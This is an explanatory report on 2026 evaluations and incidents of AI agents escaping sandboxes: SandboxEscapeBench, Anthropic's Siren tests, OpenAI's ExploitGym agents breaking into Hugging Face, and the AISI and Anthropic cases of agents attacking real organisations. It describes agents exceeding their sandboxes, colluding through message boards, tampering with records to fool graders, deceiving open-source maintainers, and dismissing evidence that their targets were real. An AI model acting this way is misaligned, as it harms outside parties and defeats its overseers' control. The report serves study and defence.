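GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. The team suggests that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. In the transcripts, however, GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 scenarios at the outset and gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. GPT-5.2's low score may therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability, and a checker can't rely on a model's reluctance when judging whether a sandbox will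 hold.

While building the benchmark, the team found four unintended escape routes, which it then closed. In two cases, models logged in to the virtual machine from the container using the default credentials that came with its software. In the other two, they exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the scenario was about. Security specialists had designed this system solely to test escapes, so less specialised teams have probably left similar gaps in their sandboxes.

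### Two months later

Within two months of the benchmark's publication, Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models on it with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 scenarios at least once. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, solved 10 (56%) at least once. Some of the difference may come from the larger token budget.

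Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once but still failed 14 times, which would be about 16% of its attempts if it had five at each scenario, as the earlier models did. The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 failures, as it did in 65% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The models caused these crashes by running destructive exploits, usually early in the attempt, and some exploits took down the whole virtual machine.

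The team counts a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. This is reasonable for measuring escapes, but it means the newest models' scores understate the trouble they cause, since a crash that takes down the evaluator's machine also ends the test. It also leaves these models' limits unclear. Their success on the hard scenarios levelled off with very large budgets, but the crashes account for much of this.

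Later models are even more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. A benchmark that an April model had saturated cannot measure how much better later models are at escaping. AISI keeps a private set of tests for its own evaluations.

The results have other limits too. Every scenario contained a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often a model would escape an up-to-date, well-configured container. The faults were also all publicly known, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find a new one. (OpenAI's July incident, in which models used a zero-day to break out of a test environment, showed that some can.) Nobody monitored the container during the attempts, and the benchmark excluded escapes from the virtual machine. But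 the models used simple software without web search or long-term memory, so a better-equipped agent might escape more often.

The most important limitation is that the models were instructed to escape. Most models under test are given some other task, and a benchmark of ability doesn't measure how likely they are to look for a way out.

### Leaving without being told

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

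Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure this tendency. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the 26 sandboxes include Docker and gVisor containers, virtual machines, and sandboxes built from the Linux features that give programs a separate view of the system. All 26 run inside a hardened outer sandbox, much as in SandboxEscapeBench.

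The tasks are typically ordinary software development or operations work. The bait might be a credential, a file or an imitation internet service. Some versions add a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or an instruction to search thoroughly. The model is never authorised to leave the sandbox. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Anthropic ran six models (Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) through them without the safeguards in its released products.

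Siren records whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use is misaligned, meaning no reasonable reading of the task would permit it. Reaching outside includes failed attempts, so it is a broader category than sandbox escape.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of the scenarios. Misaligned use, in which a model did something with outside material that it had no good reason to think was allowed, was much rarer, at 0.6% to 1.6%. The rates were much higher for the older models, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, the newer models' rates still amount to between 10 and 27 cases.

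Removing the deadlines and cost warnings that put pressure on the model changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. This suggests that much of the reaching outside came from diligence. A model told to look everywhere will also try to look outside the sandbox, and in Siren it can get there.

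### Why one test gave 3% and another 32%

Press reports in November 2026 gave very different impressions of the same models. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) appeared two weeks before *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026). Both titles mention "escapes", but the figures behind them measure different things.

According to Faisal, the risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 draws on a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, which measured how often a model in a weakened sandbox used material from outside it. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. A model that reached outside, looked around and went back to work without using anything it found would not add to these rates, but it would count towards Siren's 21% to 32%.

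The rates are consistent with one another, falling as the measure gets stricter. For Mythos 5.2, the rate is at least 21% for reaching outside, 3.1% for using what it found, and at most 1.6% for misaligned use. For Mythos 5, the rate is 39% for use and 25.8% for misaligned use. Because the two evaluations used different scenarios, a ratio of one figure to another would seem more precise than it is.

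The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore good evidence that newer models are less likely to use what they find outside the sandbox, but much weaker evidence that they reach outside less often. Mythos 5 misused something from outside in 25.8% of the Siren scenarios, so it must have reached outside in at least that many. The newer models' rates of reaching outside, 21% to 32%, are close to that minimum, but Mythos 5's true rate may have been much higher.

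The figure for misaligned use matters most to someone worried about a model's intentions. Whoever is responsible for a sandbox should worry about how often models reach outside it, because each successful case exposes a hole that a model more willing to do harm, or a malicious package that a model installs, could use.

### Caution or suspicion?

According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think that training on staying within boundaries may have helped its newer models behave better, but they have not ruled out other causes. claudenews (2026), in *When an agent can escape*, reports Anthropic's caution that the newer models may be holding back because they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an earlier disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, after an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 behaved badly, over whether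 newer models had improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated.

According to cheema, Anthropic's audits scored evaluation awareness at 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, both lower than the score for Mythos 5.2. Yet Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use in Siren was at least eight times Opus 5.5's. If awareness were the main cause of the improvement, the two models' awareness scores would probably differ more. This is weak evidence, since the audits used different situations from Siren, and a model might recognise one kind of test much better than another.

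There is more reason to doubt Mythos 5.2's result on Siren. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model, so results for Fable 5.2 are relevant. peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark made up of tempting shortcuts and saw almost no cheating in most of the environments. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws, it cheated. A model that behaves well mainly when it can recognise a trap would also do well on Siren, which consists of traps.

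The Siren figures are therefore best read as results for one family of artificial situations. 杨 reports that Anthropic warns against treating them as probabilities for real use. They could overstate the risk, because the sandboxes are unusually weak and the bait is unusually attractive, or understate it, because the model may be unusually suspicious.

### Asking the model to stay

The easiest remedy that Anthropic tried was to tell the model about the sandbox. The added instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundaries, including one to stop and report when a task needs something the model was not given. Faisal reports that this made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. These reductions are relative, so a 96% cut from a starting rate of 32% would leave a little over 1%. For Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models, the rate fell to about 2%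 or lower.

Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Without such a tool, a model that finds a weakness and can't finish its task any other way must either exploit it or give up. The tool lets the model report the weakness instead, so the people in charge learn where it is.

Another measure, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic already uses it in many of its products. Cross reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them offline. A replay uses actions that a model has already taken, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to being blocked, such as by trying another route.

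With all three measures in place, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, zero cases in 1,700 would bound the true rate at about 0.2%, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. The scenarios are variations on only 26 sandboxes, so the real uncertainty is greater.

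Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion from these results that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic deliberately weakened every wall in it. According to 杨, the company says these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws. Instructions also affect only the model that reads them. If a model installs a malicious package during a test, the package's code will run regardless of the instructions, and only the sandbox can contain it.

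### Sandboxes that were meant to hold

SandboxEscapeBench and Siren both use sandboxes with deliberate faults. The best evidence about sandboxes meant to be secure comes from records of past evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for cases in which models had reached systems they were supposed to be isolated from. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach off-limits resources outside it. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox.

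This is one company's account of its own systems, and it covers only what its search could detect, but it is consistent with the benchmark results. In early 2026, models easily exploited bad settings but still found kernel flaws difficult, and the weaknesses Anthropic found in its sandboxes were also in their settings. By that spring, at least one model could exploit the kernel flaws too, so a record built up mostly with weaker models may understate the risk from newer ones.

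Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations and restarted them after moving the high-risk ones to stronger isolation. It now also has pre-release models try to escape from its virtualisation software, so its engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find.

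## How did an OpenAI evaluation end inside Hugging Face's systems?

The escape that OpenAI reported took place in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that they were probably its own.

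### Why the test has to run real attacks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turned 898 real software flaws into tasks for AI agents. Most (520) are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg. The rest are in the Linux kernel or in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of one known flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, an attack that runs code the attacker has no right to run.

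Triggering a flaw often does no more than crash the program. Whether an attacker can do more depends on details such as how the program arranges its memory while running, which are very hard to work out by reading code. Many of the tasks also have no known solution for a grader to compare the answer with. The agent therefore attacks a live copy of the program in a separate container. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the container holds a secret string, here called a flag, that only a successful attack should reveal.

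The right flag shows that an attack worked, but not which flaw it used. In the published version of the test, a second AI agent reads the record of each attempt to judge whether it used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but got credit for only 120, because it captured the other 90 without using the intended flaw.

AI companies normally put filters around their models to block requests for help with hacking. When Wang and colleagues switched on OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit. Testing with the filters on would not have shown much about the model's abilities. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, partly to decide what safeguards they would need on release, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters. This is a sensible way to measure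 capability, but it left only the sandbox, the monitoring and the models' own training to prevent an attack on other systems.

### The one link out

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection for this test. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from Artifactory, a package service it ran inside its research network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages. The agents shared a single copy of Artifactory, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

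Agents had started misusing the package service two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, on May 8, was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them, so it tried and failed to reach the internet through the service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in the service to get online. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access around then.

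On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

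This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent what followed. Its monitoring had raised an alert, and responders had identified much of the problem two weeks before anything happened to Hugging Face. The alert may have seemed less urgent because, in a test of hacking ability, an agent scanning a network looks much like one doing its job.

The agents carried on until their traffic knocked out the package service on July 4. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. They removed the shared credential and reported the flaw behind the administrator access to the service's maker. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Other people at the company had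 seen it in late May and again in June.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. They later exploited a zero-day in it, separate from the flaw that OpenAI had just dealt with. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to go online directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, so the agent went through the package service, which was still open.

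### Inside Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 of them used a new message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public with filters that OpenAI had turned off for this evaluation.

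The agents suspected that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks or records of other attempts. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used this kind of access to upload malicious datasets. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets users upload, and while processing these, they first leaked credentials and then ran the agents' code. Because its business requires it to open files from strangers, Hugging Face was in much the same position as an evaluator who runs a model's output.

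In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private benchmark data. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and confirmed that the software the company distributes was clean.

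Many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR could not find out why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How two companies found the same intruder

Hugging Face detected the attack when its security system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged a suspicious combination of signals. The company then wanted to use AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It tried leading commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The attackers themselves ran without filters. Hugging Face ended up using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

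OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its own research infrastructure, which the agents had gone on to attack. The alert seemed unrelated to the breach. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package service while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

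OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and 23 days after the June 27 alert. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. The alert that started the investigation was about OpenAI's own systems, so it isn't clear how long OpenAI would have taken if the agents had left those systems alone.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often very explicit. But the company had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so the additional warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

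### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents appear to have almost never sought help with tasks that some model had solved.

Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible rather than just hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws in their target programs may not be exploitable, and METR cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks. That share is lower than the estimate, probably because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, so an agent could "solve" an impossible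 task by finding a different flaw.

An impossible task need not cause trouble if the agent gives up, but OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be highly persistent. For this test, it also let some agents reason far more than its products allow. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. OpenAI's summary of the incident discusses this under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit", which is fair because the agents had nothing to gain from reporting that a task was impossible.

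Training had also rewarded them for going around obstacles. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full rights on the machine and used them to change the time, which earned it a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the experimental model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

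Neither the social media task nor the spreadsheet task in May had anything to do with hacking. In August 2026, a model also got past its network limits while working on an ordinary website task in an OpenAI coding evaluation. As in Siren, mundane work was enough to make an agent look for a way out.

### The check that OpenAI never ran

When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility on July 21, it described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. But the agents already had a method for producing the flags when they attacked Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they took less than four hours to develop this universal cheat.

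The agents didn't think a stolen flag would be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper online and knew that the published test includes a judge that checks how the agent got its flag. They spent the next few days trying to make a stolen flag look legitimate, including by tampering with the records of their own actions. Getting into Hugging Face became part of this effort. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

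OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The agents' goal matters for prevention. If they were mostly looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the incentive. If they were mostly trying to learn about the grader, this would not have helped much, because they already had answers they considered too risky to use.

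In fact, OpenAI had never set up the judge. Its grader checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have submitted the stolen flag on the first day and received full marks. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Graders may still need to check for cheating, but the episode shows that an agent's behaviour can depend on the grader it expects instead of the one it has. An evaluator who knows the real grader is simple could easily miss this.

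### What the agents knew

The agents can't have badly misunderstood their instructions, which told them to use only the intended flaw. METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps, such as emailing a researcher to ask for access, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

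The agents strongly influenced one another through their messages. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results might help the group. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks using an approved tool. In the evaluation they were supposed to work alone, but they treated unfamiliar agents on the message board as teammates.

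### How unusual was it?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI also notes that its products have protections that were missing here. In preliminary experiments, models given the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product tried to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym at less than 1% of the original rate.

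Some of METR's figures support this reading. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents posted on the message board, so most agents never came close to reaching Hugging Face's systems. But over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board during the attack took part in it. These agents were not a random sample, since most had come to the board because they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. Even so, a safety case is weak if it relies on agents not finding each other.

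The contributing factors don't look very rare either. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to make sure every task can be solved as intended, and it had made the model persistent on purpose. Message boards appeared in May, and after OpenAI erased the old one, a new one appeared within two days of the July restart. On July 19, agents based on a different experimental model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI is probably right that a break-in on this scale needed an unlucky combination of events, but the behaviour that led to it had been recurring for two months. In its own summary, published on the same day as the technical report, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which fits the evidence better than "outlier".

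METR's investigation is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this model often adopted the agents' point of view and may have made them look better than they were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

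The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. Answering these questions would settle whether the incident was an outlier, and most of the evidence published on them so far comes from OpenAI.

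## What harm can a test do when nothing escapes?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to reach Hugging Face. In other tests in 2026, models attacked outsiders through internet connections that were already open. As a side effect of a test, an agent with an ordinary connection can open accounts, send emails, upload files and try passwords on other people's systems.

### An attack on an open-source project

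In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are networks built to imitate those of real organisations. An agent had to break into a range and find a hidden flag. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym.

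Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to show much about any one model.

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single effort. Willison (2026) describes a diagram of this effort from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then submitted a change containing malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on.

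To get the change accepted, the agent emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding tool that might read it. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. Despite the isolation, running the code briefly gave the agent access to that person's sandbox. The agent denied the accusation, used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

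One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had communicated in much the same way through a package service, but these messages were on a public website.

On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had begun acting outside their task on July 25. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had none specifically for the evaluation. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow.

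### Did the agents just find a loophole?

AISI had not told the agents not to deceive anyone or use the internet against other people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible to the agent unless it exceeded the task's scope. After reading the prompt, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

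This criticism of the prompt is fair, but it doesn't explain everything the agents did. According to AISI, some of them behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. An agent that thinks it is following the rules also has little reason to rewrite its earlier posts when someone challenges it.

A later experiment removed most of the ambiguity. When a model's record of its work on a long task grows too large, the software condenses it into a summary and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue with imitation tools that had no internet access.

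After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The team then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, which left no loophole, and it attacked in three of 25 replays. However, this order appeared in the model's own summary instead of in a message from its operators, where it would normally be, so it may have carried less weight.

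### The connection Anthropic didn't know about

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for something similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the search had missed.

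An outside company, Irregular, had built all of the evaluations involved. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and in four separate runs the model failed to find the flag, discovered the real company's website and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

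In another incident, an unreleased research model was still working when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, the model reached the internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, classified some nearby computers as part of an exercise for other contestants, and broke into one company's systems.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer succeed and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found the open connection, gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

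(In the remaining incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real machines installed.)

As in OpenAI's evaluation, several of these agents were working on a task that had become impossible, and they had no accepted way to stop. Anthropic tested whether this mattered by replaying the research model's run with a new instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target. Permission to stop might therefore have prevented this breach even with the internet connection open.

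None of the organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had noticed the intrusion, so a team that waits for complaints may never learn what its tests have done. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such severe cases are rare, but the wider search relied on automatic screening, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

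### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

Only 1% of the reasoning steps from the early version of Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility that the model was attacking an unrelated party, and none mentioned whether it had permission.

Opus 4.7 realised it had found a real website with real users, but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic paused replays of the attack to question the model. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to be there. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted.

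Mythos 5 tended to explain the evidence away. It recognised early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and then decided that it wasn't. It based this partly on the computers around it giving the date as 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment, although the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mistake in about 12% of Mythos 5's answers when they asked whether the maintainer was real.

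The research model ran experiments to check whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as grounds for cautious optimism, because the model that stopped was the newest of the three.

The research model's good behaviour in the original run seems to have been partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within 10 actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped later if the replays had gone on longer.

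The replays also show that information about permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. The model already believed the company was real, and extra evidence had no effect. It went on to interact with the real site in about 69% of unchanged replays, 23% of those where a notice on the site forbade access, and none of those where a note from the operator forbade it.

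Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It acted the same way when given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, although what it wrote changed. But a single line stating unambiguously that a host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns after reading it. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a rule that appears only in the opening prompt may be much less effective by the time it matters.

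### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. The argument for this view is that Anthropic had told the models to attack a network and had incorrectly said they couldn't reach the internet. A model that relied on those instructions would treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

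Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September after a closer analysis. It now thinks it was wrong to treat the models' reasoning as a reliable account of what they believed. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, it classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of its reasoning steps had clearly treated new evidence as coming from real systems. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

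Some of this gap may be justified, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation has more reason to be sceptical about a realistic website than one shown a single piece of evidence in isolation. But that difference doesn't explain why stronger evidence changed Mythos 5's statements without changing its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

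The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed a shared supplier of evaluations rather than "four independent model failures". The shared supplier explains why all four models had a connection they shouldn't have had, but not the AISI incident, in which the evaluators provided the connection on purpose and Mythos 5 again described real people as simulated.

Evidence also suggests that a training decision made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

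The later assessment is more convincing. Newer models did better in most of the same situations, so the misconfigured network made an attack possible but not inevitable. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been isolated as intended, and this is almost certainly true.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the organisations involved. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a company report for a separate METR review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it can't establish what happened in these runs.

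### The same problem in malware research

Malware researchers had to decide how much internet access to allow in their tests long before AI evaluators did. Malware that waits for a server's commands may reveal almost nothing without an internet connection, but with an unrestricted one it may send spam or attack other people's computers from the researcher's network.

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) described a way to avoid both extremes. Over six years, they had developed GQ, a "farm" of machines for running malware. GQ separately handles each network connection that a program tries to open. It can let the connection through, slow it down, drop it, redirect it to a different destination or to a fake service inside the farm, or pass it on with altered contents.

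Suppose a program sends spam on command. Researchers could let it connect to the server that issues the orders, but divert its outgoing email to a fake mail server that accepts every message and delivers none. The program would then behave as if it were succeeding.

Researchers using GQ can work out the right policy as they test. They first block everything from leaving the farm and run the program to see what it attempts. They then allow only the connections they understand and consider safe, and repeat the process until the program behaves normally. Because connections are blocked by default, anything unexpected stays inside.

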